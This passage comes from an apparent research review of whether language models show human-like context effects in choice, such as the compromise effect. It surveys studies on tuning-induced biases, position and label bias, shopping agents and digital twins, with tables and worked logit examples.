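Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning either introduces human-like biases or amplifies existing ones. They had no base version of GPT-4 for comparison. GPT-4 scored 0.38 for the attraction effect when the target was expensive, the study's highest score for that effect, and 0.05 when the target was cheap.

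Some of the apparent increase may not come from human preferences. Base DaVinci almost always picked the last option. The researchers presented the options in every order, so a model that always picks the last one would choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, for a score of −0.17. DaVinci's scores were −0.15 and −0.17. If tuning only trained such a model to compare the options and reject the inferior one, its score would rise to zero without any human-like bias. This could account for all of DaVinci-003's improvement with expensive targets and about two-thirds of its improvement with cheap ones.

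That explanation can't account for scores as high as 0.20, 0.24 or 0.38. But each of the three models with those scores showed a clear attraction effect for only one kind of target. Flan-T5 showed it for cheap targets, and Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4 showed it for expensive ones. Flan-T5's negative score is partly because it already chose the expensive option nearly 100% of the time when there were only two options, which left no room for an increase. Even so, the table doesn't suggest that tuning consistently activated a human preference.

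Results on two other biases give the study's general conclusion firmer support. The certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one that is worth more on average, rose from a score of 0.00 in base DaVinci to 0.67 in DaVinci-003. Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable, also rose after tuning in all three model families. Itzhak and colleagues left open whether tuning creates such biases or brings out tendencies that the base model already has.

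In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether biases come from a model's initial training or its instruction data. They used two base models, OLMo and T5, whose tuned versions had different biases. They tuned each model on its own usual instruction data and on the other's, repeating each combination three times with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models with the same instruction data should have similar bias profiles if biases come from that data, while models with the same base should be more alike if biases come from the initial training.

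The base model mattered more than the instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly the models fall into groups, with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, and random grouping scored 0.01. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers. The base model's advantage is statistically significant, but a score of 0.10 means the groups overlapped heavily.

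These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if initial training leaves a tendency that becomes visible only after tuning. OLMo's certainty-effect score went from 0.00 in the base model to −0.13 after its original tuning, and T5's went from 0.09 to 0.17. Most models with swapped instruction data kept the direction associated with their base model, which suggests that the instruction data did not determine it.

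This partly supports the inheritance view, because it traces the biases to the stage when a model reads most of its human text. But OLMo and T5 both learned from human text and show certainty effects in opposite directions, so they can't both have copied the usual human preference. They also have different architectures, so a trait that comes from the base model could come from its architecture rather than the text. The later study used the certainty effect and belief bias from the 2023 experiments but not the attraction effect, so its results apply to the compromise effect only by analogy.

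### Human-like shifts in newer models

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering about 140,000 product choices and 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each question offered a standard and a premium version of a product, and was asked with the options in both orders. The researchers added a cue about the purchase before the question. "Hedonic" cues suggested buying for pleasure, such as a small treat after earning a reward. Others were "functional", such as an ordinary replacement.

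Like people, every model chose the premium version more often after hedonic cues than after functional ones, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. The treat cue had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had the smallest, but still raised the premium share by 36%. More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the most sensitive, and letting four Qwen models reason before answering increased the effect in two and reduced it in none.

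Some of these shifts may be good service, because an assistant should lean toward the cheaper version when a shopper wants to replace something without overpaying. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some cues effectively specify what kind of buyer the model should be. The gift card is a better test of whether models share a human quirk, because the shopper keeps any unspent balance.

They also tested whether the models follow the process their theory proposes for people, in which a hedonic cue makes a person care more about quality and less about price. They varied price and quality slightly to see how strongly each affected the choice, using the ten models whose internal scores they could read. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. In 12% both changes went against the prediction, and in 62% only one went as predicted. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models'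 decision mechanisms differ from human ones. However, they took their predictions from theory and earlier experiments and did not give people the same questions.

None of this can show a compromise effect, because with two options there is no middle. One product is cheaper and the other is better, and a cue that makes the better one more popular doesn't make it a middle option. "Context" here also refers to the shopper's situation, not to the other products on offer. The researchers could use their materials for a real test, because they wrote five versions of each product in order of price and quality. They could compare choices between the second and third versions with choices among the second, third and fourth. If there were a compromise effect, the third version would gain on the second when the fourth was added. They would then need to repeat the test, adding the first version instead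 of the fourth.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented 307 moral dilemmas, each with two conflicting courses of action, to people and 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and a fourth option that reframed the problem. They shuffled the four options to limit position bias. People chose the compromise most often, as did most of the models.

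That looks like a shared taste for the middle, but it depended heavily on who had written the compromise.

| Who chose | Compromise written by people | Compromise written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| Average of 15 models | 25.9% | 52.1% |

Picking at random from four options would give 25%, so on average the models showed almost no preference for compromises written by people. Choi and colleagues point out that the two columns come from different dilemmas, so the difference may reflect the dilemmas as well as the writing. Still, people's choices hardly varied between the two sets. The models may have been responding to clearer or more familiar wording as much as to moderation.

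A compromise effect requires an existing option to become the middle one. Here, the researchers added the middle option itself, so its popularity does not demonstrate the effect. It may have been a better plan than either of the others, in which case choosing it was sensible.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) come closer to the right kind of test in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose among investments described by expected return and risk. Adding a third investment that was strictly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which was among the rules the models followed least well. The models' rankings of the investments stayed fairly stable, so the violations affected actual choices only when two investments were almost equally attractive. Newer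 models can therefore violate independence too, but a violation is human-like only if the preference moves in the same direction as people's preferences do. A strictly worse third option also cannot turn either of the others into a compromise.

It is also unclear whether reasoning would weaken a model's compromise effect. In people, its effect seems to depend on the task, and the closest evidence on models concerns other influences. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six recent models make 21,600 choices in a simulated online grocery store. With more reasoning, the models were less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to social influence. They also cite a 2025 study by Bösch that found the attraction effect in such shopping agents. Reasoning may well change which human-like influences a model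 shows, but this evidence does not establish that it removes the compromise effect.

*Do large language models reproduce human context effects in consumer choice?* is a planned study that would give people and models identical product choices and compare the direction and size of each context effect. It is a registered report, which means researchers submit the methods and analysis for review before they collect data. The study had no data as of June 2026, and the results on the project's website were placeholders. The plan includes a separate category, labeled "ANTI", for models whose choices shift in the opposite direction from people's.

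## The view that models choose by rules of their own

A model could learn from human text how people compare products without acquiring their preference for middle options. It might buy whatever has the highest rating, or the lowest price when ratings are equal, and do so more consistently than a person would. A model following this rule would rarely buy the middle camera, which is neither the highest rated nor the cheapest. Basu Mallik and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a rule based only on which option is best on each attribute can never pick a compromise, because a compromise isn't the best on any attribute.

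There is good evidence that many models choose in roughly this way, but much less about how adding a third option affects their choices. A model that seldom picks the middle option could still show a compromise effect.

### What a steep preference does to the middle option

The logit model gives each option a score, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and divides by the total for all options to get a share. Suppose three options are evenly spaced, so that each step along the range changes the score by d. The middle option's share is then

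1 / (1 + e^d + e^−d)

The table gives this share for several values of d. In the last column, the middle option's score includes a compromise bonus of 0.5, which applies only when the option has a neighbor on each side.

| Change in score per step (d) | Middle option's share | Share with compromise bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 45% |
| 1 | 24% | 35% |
| 2 | 12% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% |

Without the bonus, the middle option never gets more than a third of the choices. That column has no context effect, because the plain logit model obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives. The same bonus adds 12 points to the middle option's share when the chooser is indifferent, but only 3 when the preference is steep. A low middle share is therefore not evidence against a compromise effect, and a model with steep preferences could have a compromise effect that few experiments would detect.

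Real models can be this decisive. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, fitted logit models to hotel bookings by 28 language models. For GPT-5.4, the weight on the logarithm of price was −7.02, and the estimates imply a weight of about 3.0 on each point of guest review score. Take three hotels where each step up costs a third more and adds 0.2 to the review score. The higher price lowers the score by 7.02 × ln(4/3), or 2.02, and the better reviews raise it by 0.60, for a net fall of 1.42 per step. GPT-5.4 would book the cheapest hotel about 77% of the time, the middle one 19% and the most expensive 4%. Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, leans the other way. With weights of about −0.80 and 3.25, it would book the most expensive hotel 48% of the time and the middle one 31%. (Kireyev ran the models at temperature zero, so these shares describe choices across many similar menus, not random variation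 within one.)

### Ratings first, then price

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents chose products by something close to a fixed order of priorities. Their system, ABxLab, alters the pages of a simulated online shop before an agent reads them. In more than 80,000 trials, agents built on 17 models opened the pages of competing products, wrote notes and put one product in the cart. In the main trials, the agents chose between two products from the same category, with prices at most 50% apart and ratings within 10 points out of 100.

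The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen, for six of the models and for people.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 81 | 12 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 9 | 13 |
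| People | 5 | 9 | not tested |

A higher rating added between 34 and 81 points for 14 of the 17 models. When ratings were equal, the models usually chose by price. When the researchers made the prices equal too, the product that had been cheaper lost its advantage, so the models had been responding to the price itself. Once one product was clearly cheaper, cutting its price further had only a modest effect. Telling an agent that its user was on a tight budget made price the main factor in its choices. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents go by rating first, then price, then promotional messages.

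A model that chooses this way has little reason to pick a compromise, because it doesn't give up a little quality to save a little money. But the instruction was to add "the best product" to the cart, with no budget or information about the user's tastes, and picking the higher-rated product is a reasonable way to follow it. The human data are also limited. Thirty people made 50 choices each, and neither their 5-point response to ratings nor their 9-point response to price was statistically significant, so the true human responses could be much larger.

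Kireyev found that models also differ in their preferences. The 3,600 PriceBench tasks used 179 real New York hotels, with half the tasks offering two hotels and half offering three. Five models nearly always chose whichever hotel was listed first. The others responded to the hotels themselves, but on identical pairs GPT-5.4's choices averaged $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393. For a room at around $250, the 20 models with reliable estimates valued one extra point of review score at between $68 and $1,071. The highest comparable human figure that Kireyev derived from earlier studies was about $61. No people did the PriceBench tasks, and the earlier studies measured somewhat different things, so the gap between models and people is only suggestive.

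These preferences are less settled than "rules" might imply. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason in writing before it answered cut the value it placed on a review point from $1,020 to $147. Telling models to book for a value-conscious client unexpectedly made all six models tested lean further toward quality. The ranking of models by how strongly they favored quality mostly stayed the same.

If a model applied the same weights to every menu, its choices from pairs should predict its choices from longer lists. Kireyev tested this on five models with lists of five hotels. Weights estimated from pairs predicted the model's choice 42–52% of the time, against 20% by chance. So a good part of a model's preference carries over, but the menu could still have a considerable effect. The three-hotel tasks could help test for one. Kireyev used them to check the price weights, but did not test whether models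 chose the middle hotel more often than those weights predicted.

### Menus with a middle option

The plainest example of models skipping the middle option comes from agents subscribing to a newspaper. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) built a working copy of an Austrian news site and supplied fictitious card details. In three of their tasks, an agent could choose any digital subscription, and each model attempted each task ten times.

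| Model | Basic | Plus | Plus XL | Total sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 2 | 8 | 23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 0 | 20 | 27 |

Gemini's other two sign-ups appear to be combined print and digital packages, the most expensive subscriptions on the site. Across the three models, only 5 of 80 sign-ups were for Plus, the middle tier. Claude mostly bought the cheapest subscription and Gemini the most expensive, but both rarely bought Plus.

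The result is striking, but the study was very small. All 80 sign-ups came from the same page, so Plus may simply have been a poor deal. One task asked for a subscription only if there was a free trial, and another asked the agent to enter a prize draw that required one. Either instruction could have affected the choice of tier. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

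The study also cannot show whether GPT-4o showed a compromise effect, because it had no page with only two tiers for comparison. GPT-4o chose Basic or Plus in 15 runs, and chose Plus in 2 of them (13%). If Plus had received 5% on a page without Plus XL, adding Plus XL would have raised its share relative to Basic, which is the weak form of the compromise effect. If Plus had received 30%, adding Plus XL would have lowered that share.

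Cherep and colleagues ran a similar check with 20 sets of three products and six models. Having the highest rating added 74 to 98 points to a product's chance of being chosen, and having the lowest price added 42 to 57. A product with neither advantage can't have been chosen often. But the researchers did not report how often agents chose the middle product, and they did not compare the sets of three with matching pairs.

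### The digital twins

The most direct test so far compares menus of two options with menus of three. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked to respond as that person would. In the part on context effects, 501 people each made three hypothetical purchases, choosing among printers, televisions or phone plans described by price and quality. One menu had two options, one added a decoy to test the attraction effect, and one added an extreme option to test the compromise effect. The twins then chose from the same menus. The researchers wrote new product descriptions and preregistered the main analysis.

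In the table, a positive coefficient means that the third option made the target more popular.

| Effect | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 (p = .01) | −0.24 (p = .10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = .38) | −0.54 (p < .001) |

People showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed a compromise effect, and the twins showed the reverse, choosing the target significantly less often when it was in the middle.

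The twins' result is hard to interpret because the human participants showed no compromise effect overall. The menus may have been unable to produce one in anyone. They traded price against quality and compared pairs with trios, and the meta-analysis of human studies found weaker effects with both features. People who took longer to choose did show a significant compromise effect, which fits the earlier evidence from time limits, but Peng and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. The twins were also meant to imitate particular people, so a twin that showed no compromise effect would have matched the average participant. The study would be much stronger evidence that models differ from people if people had shown a clear effect and the twins had shown none.

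The reversal in the twins has a fairly ordinary explanation. Across all menus, their odds of choosing the target were roughly 18 times as high as people's, so the target's share had little room to rise and plenty to fall. The analysis measured the target's outright share, so it tested the strong form of the effect. A chooser who always wants the highest quality would pick the better of two televisions, then switch when a still better one was added. This would register as a large reverse compromise effect even though the chooser's preferences had not changed. Relative shares would help to separate this from a real dislike of the middle option.

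The twins predicted their person's choice 58% of the time with two options, 59% in the attraction menus and 55% in the compromise menus. Random guessing would give 50%, 33% and 33%, but it is easy to beat, particularly when almost nobody wants the decoy. A twin that knew nothing about its person could always choose the target and be right as often as people chose it. Across all the outcomes in the project, adding the 500 answers raised accuracy only from 0.734 to 0.748, where 1 is perfect. So the twins' choices seem to come mostly from the underlying model, which makes the study more relevant to models in general than its design suggests.

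Two other experiments in the same project suggest caution with well-known materials. When asked about organ donation in the exact wording of a famous study, the twins tended to keep the preselected option, as the study's original participants had, but the people they were imitating did not. With a lightly altered question about green energy, people followed the preselected option, but the twins showed no significant tendency to. The twins may have been reproducing a published finding in the first case, though two questions are too few to establish that.

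### When a new option hurts its neighbor

The set of options offered can also affect a model's choices in a way that would make it less likely to pick the middle one. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. Jev sorted short texts, such as messages from bank customers, into categories. The researchers took the right label and the strongest competing label, added a third, and measured how the odds between the first two changed.

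Every kind of added label shifted those odds by more than random variation could explain. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it, which raised the odds of the right answer by about 10%. A paraphrase of the wrong answer raised them by about 44%. With cameras, this red-bus pattern would work against the middle camera, the opposite of what happened in the Minolta experiment.

The result applies only loosely to product choices, because the options were categories and one of them was correct. A comparison with two other systems is more generally useful. One scored each label separately, and its odds barely changed when a label was added. The other read all the labels together in a prompt, as a chatbot reads a list of options, and its odds typically changed by a factor of two or three. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about each label, its answers no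 longer depended on the list, but it picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often. So reading the options together exposes a model to context effects but may also help it choose well.

### Whether more capable models are more human-like

In PriceBench, more capable models chose more decisively. Across 18 models with scores on a public capability index, capability correlated at 0.63 with how well a hotel's attributes explained a model's choices. Stronger models still differed in how much they valued quality over price, which had no significant relation to capability.

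The logit table above implies that the menu should affect choices less when preferences are firmer. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern for purchase cues, which had less effect the more certain a model was of its choice. But the cues still swayed the strongest models, so decisiveness can't be the full explanation.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of human biases, put 16 questions from psychology to 12 models, 100 times each, and found that the results depend on the type of question. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, and the other ten were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability from evidence, and had correct answers. The paper counts an answer as rational if it followed standard economic theory, and as human-like if it departed from the theory in the way people most often do.

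One preference question uses a well-known pair of gambles. After receiving $1,000, people usually take a certain $500 over a 50% chance of another $1,000. After receiving $2,000, they usually prefer a 50% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $500. The final amounts are the same in both cases, so switching from the certain option to the gamble is inconsistent with expected utility theory. A model that switches as people do counts as human-like.

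Newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Newer and larger models gave more rational answers to the belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the more human-like preferences, and that more data and computing power may explain the more rational beliefs, but they did not test either idea.

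The compromise effect looks more like a question of preference, since no camera is the correct choice. If so, later models should show more of it, and GPT-4 did show it more clearly than GPT-3.5 in the hiring experiment. But part of the effect in people may come from inferences they draw from the menu, which are a matter of belief. A better reasoner might then choose the middle option when the menu is informative and ignore the menu when it isn't. The 16 questions can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they concern gambles, delays and forecasts rather than a product that becomes the middle option.

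The study also conflicts less with PriceBench than it first appears to. "Human-like" here means matching the most common human answer. If 70% of people pick an option and a model picks it in all 100 runs, the model counts as fully human-like, even though its choices vary far less than people's do. A model can therefore get closer to the most common human answer while its choices become less varied than people's. The increase in human-like preferences was statistically significant between older and newer models but not between smaller and larger ones. The newest models in the study were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, all now several generations old.

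Prompts could make the answers more or less rational. Telling a model to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 points. Adding a summary of the human errors described by prospect theory, with advice to avoid them, made rational answers to the three questions about that theory about 29% less common and human-like answers about 20% more common. A model may reproduce a bias because the prompt mentions it, so a prompt that mentions the compromise effect would be a poor way to test for it.

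A comparison across generations would have to balance the options separately for each model. For example, Kireyev estimated that GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra point of review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, would pay $500. A hotel rated half a point higher than a $250 one would have to cost about $310 for GPT-5.4 to be indifferent between them, and about $680 for Nano. If both models saw the same two prices, at least one of them would strongly prefer one hotel from the start.

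## The view that apparent middle preferences come from order and labels

Suppose a streaming service sells plans at $5, $10 and $20 a month, and a model always picks the plan listed second. It picks the $10 plan whether the prices are listed in ascending or descending order. Only the other four orders show that it chooses by position, because they list the $5 or $20 plan second.

| Order on the page | Plan the model buys |
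|---|---|
| $5, $10, $20 | $10 |
| $20, $10, $5 | $10 |
| $10, $5, $20 | $5 |
| $20, $5, $10 | $5 |
| $5, $20, $10 | $20 |
| $10, $20, $5 | $20 |

Researchers who compare two options usually show them in both orders, which is enough to balance out the effect of a habit of picking by position. With three options, reversing the list is not enough, because a mid-priced plan listed second stays second. A habit of picking the second option would then look like a very consistent preference for the mid-priced plan. Showing the options in all six orders balances out its effect.

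Even a partial habit of picking the second line can look like a preference for the middle option. A model that picks the second line in a third of its runs and chooses at random in the rest would choose the $10 plan from a sorted list of three 56% of the time, about the same as the 57% of students who chose the middle Minolta.

Plenty of evidence shows that order and labels affect models' choices. It is less clear that they push models toward the middle, because many models favor the first option and some avoid the middle ones.

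### Letters and places

Researchers first noticed order effects in comparisons of two answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested judging models in 2023 and found that swapping the two answers changed some verdicts, most often in favor of the answer shown first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that judging models still do this. Four models each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same slot both times, and so changed its winner, for 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%, about the rate expected from random choice.

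The direction of the order effect also varies between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned heavily toward the second answer. Among 908 order-dependent verdicts, it favored the second answer in both orders in 794 cases and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position.

A four-option exam question has two middle options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave 20 models questions from three standard tests. In one check, they counted how often two of the models chose each letter on 1,000 questions whose correct answers were split evenly among the four letters.

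| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 34.6% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.5% | 25.6% | 32.3% | 19.6% |

GPT-3.5 chose B or C 58% of the time, though only half the correct answers were B or C. Its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.2% when every correct answer was moved to C, and fell to 60.9% when every correct answer was moved to D. Llama 30B did best when the correct answers were all A.

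The researchers tested whether the bias came from the options' letters or their positions. They measured how much each model's success at finding the correct answer varied with the answer's letter, as a standard deviation in percentage points. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, this was 5.5. It was still 5.1 when they scrambled the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. Most of this model's bias therefore followed the letters. The comparison is imperfect because, without letters, GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option in full. Several other models, including Llama 30B, kept a pronounced bias even without letters, so position also matters, though its effect is irregular.

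Simple prompts did little to reduce GPT-3.5's figure. It was still 6.1 when the prompt noted that the options were in random order, and it fell only to 4.5 when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current models. Buchanan and Foster replaced the labels A and B in their investment menus with random ones and found no meaningful difference. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) describes a planned test to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position, but the researchers could not run it because none of the models returned usable token probabilities.

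### How PriDe removes a label preference

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability a model gives to a letter as the product of two things, rescaled so that the letters add up to 1:

observed probability of a letter ∝ preference for the letter × preference for the option behind it

Here is how that could create a false taste for the middle plan.

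| | A: $5 plan | B: $10 plan | C: $20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the letter | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Preference for the plan | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Observed choice | 38% | 46% | 15% |

The model prefers the $5 plan but usually answers B. Dividing each observed share by the model's preference for that letter, then rescaling the results to sum to 100%, recovers the original shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.

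PriDe estimates the letter preference by running the same question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under each letter. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Because every letter is paired with the same options, the options contribute equally to all the averages, and any remaining differences come from the letters. The estimate requires only a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and is then applied to the rest. With a 5% sample, PriDe would take about 1.15 runs per four-option question on average, compared with four if every question were rotated.

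A real compromise effect would remain after this correction, because the model would favor the middle plan whatever its letter. But PriDe can't show whether the bias came from letters or positions, because A normally comes first and B second, and it removes both biases together. It also assumes that the order of the options doesn't change how the model judges them, which is risky in a test of the compromise effect. In the three rotations of the streaming list, the $5 plan comes just before the $10 plan twice. If a model judges each plan against the one it has just read, three rotations won't balance the comparison, and researchers need all six orders.

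### A preference for the middle slot

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) give the clearest evidence that models can favor the middle position itself. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the strongest of several résumés or the best paint color for a child's room. The options came in four tiers of quality, and they showed each set of three in all six orders.

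When the options were good, the models tended to pick the first. When the options were poor, the models generally shifted toward later positions, which for two of the three sometimes meant the middle. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle color in the second-lowest tier, whichever color that was. Claude 3 Haiku picked the middle color 83% of the time in the lowest tier. GPT-4o-mini also favored the middle résumé in three of the four tiers. In one tier of colors, Llama 3 8B picked the first and last equally often and never the middle.

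A price-sorted list of mediocre products could therefore produce a strong "compromise effect" in GPT-4o-mini without any comparison of prices. But the researchers deliberately chose materials sensitive to order, keeping only sets of three in which each option won in at least one order. Their figures therefore show how strong the bias can be but are little evidence of how often it decides a choice. All three models are also small and date from 2024.

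Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found that people who write multiple-choice tests tend to put the correct answer in a middle position, and that people who guess tend to look for it there. Yin and colleagues' description of the middle-slot preference as having no clear human analogue therefore seems too strong. A model could have learned the same preference from exam questions in its training data. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues considered whether uneven answer keys in training data cause label bias, but found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suspect that training data interacts with model size and other factors.

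### Breaking ties or changing real preferences

A model that has to choose between two equally good options can choose by their position in the list. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which infers models' values from their choices between pairs of outcomes, interprets order effects as a model's way of expressing indifference. If that is right, order effects do little harm, and averaging over both orders gives an even split, which is the correct result.

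Several results fit this interpretation. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models menus in which A and B were the same investment, and had them answer without written reasoning. GPT-4o put almost all its probability on one label. Llama 3.1 8B split its probability most evenly, at roughly 58% to 42%. Yet every model favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent picked the first of two products in 56% of nearly 15,000 trials. The share was about 65% in trials where the other information gave it little reason to prefer either product.

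Buchanan and Foster go further and say that position bias appears only when the investments are identical. The perfect scores for choosing the better investment don't establish this, because they were calculated after the effect of position had been averaged out. The average could have hidden cases where position outweighed a real difference in one of the two orders. Buchanan and Foster also suggest that the models with the strongest label bias are the ones whose preferences shift most when a third investment appears. But the published scores for these two effects have a correlation of only about 0.24 across the 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, had one of the worst scores for treating identical investments alike and one of the better ones for ignoring a third. The shifts that followed the addition of a third investment also remained after the correction for position, so order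 can't fully explain them.

Forcing judging models to pick a winner contributes to order bias. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), models that could declare a tie did so every time they saw two identical answers. But when only one answer displayed something that looked like a citation, that difference caused order to affect their verdicts.

Yin and colleagues separate indifference from weak preference by changing the temperature. They show a model two options in both orders, first at temperature zero and then at temperature 1, where its answers vary more.

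- A preference is **robust** if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature zero and still favors it at temperature 1.
- It is **fragile** if order decides the choice at temperature zero, but one option wins more often overall at temperature 1.
- The model is **indifferent** if order decides at temperature zero and the options tie at temperature 1.

Their example of a fragile preference has option a worth 5.0 and option b worth 5.1, with a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. At temperature zero the first option always wins, so each option gets half the choices across the two orders. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction added to the first option's value, option b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its overall share is 62.5%, which reveals the preference for b that the position bonus had hidden.

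At temperature zero, order decided at least 98% of choices in all 12 combinations of model and color tier. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a statistically significant preference for one color, so in those cases order was overriding a preference rather than breaking a tie. In the résumé tests, order sometimes led the models to pick the less preferred candidate, including in one pair where the preferred candidate won 1.5 times as often overall. Still, a fragile preference is by definition weak enough for position to overturn, so the model usually prefers the other option only slightly.

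Tests of the compromise effect work best when the original options are about equally attractive, but that is also when the order of the options has the most influence.

Counterbalancing also doesn't show which option is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges agreed with the reference answer on only 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same in both orders. On pairs where the verdict changed with order, they agreed with it 47–51% of the time. A rate near 50% is nearly inevitable for those pairs, because a judge that picks a different winner in each order must be right exactly once.

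### Middle columns in online shops

Shop pages have rows and columns, so a product can be in the middle of the page without being in the middle of a list. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop called ACES that shows eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and reviews at random, and estimated how much each position added to a product's chance of selection. All three models favored the top row, but they differed on the columns. If all eight products were identical, the estimates imply these shares for each column, with both rows combined:

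| Model | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Suppose a shop arranged each row from cheapest to most expensive, and the products were otherwise equally attractive to the models. Claude would choose from the two mid-priced columns 65% of the time, and a researcher might conclude that it preferred moderate prices. GPT-4.1 would choose from them 33% of the time and seem to prefer low prices. Gemini would choose from them 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, although it strongly preferred the third column to the second.

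For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference. Strong position effects remained when the agents received the products as a plain text list without images, so the effects don't come only from how a model processes a page visually. They are also unstable. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

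Other agents avoid the middle. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page. Human shoppers were less likely to inspect a listing the further down the page it was. Position affected the agents' final choice mostly when they used little reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed one. In a list sorted by price, this penalty would make agents less likely to choose the middle-priced option, which could hide a real compromise effect. If Nitu and colleagues' newspaper page listed its tiers by price, the penalty might also help explain why agents so rarely bought the middle subscription.

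Order has only a small effect on some recent models. In the hotel study, the average model recommended a hotel 2.4 percentage points less often when it was third of five than when it was first, and 3.7 points less often when it was last. Much of this effect came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favored the first hotel by about 26 points. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and models chose from randomly ordered lists, and position affected people more than it affected most of the models. Order could therefore bias human studies too, including the one of restaurant bills.

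### What averaging over orders can hide

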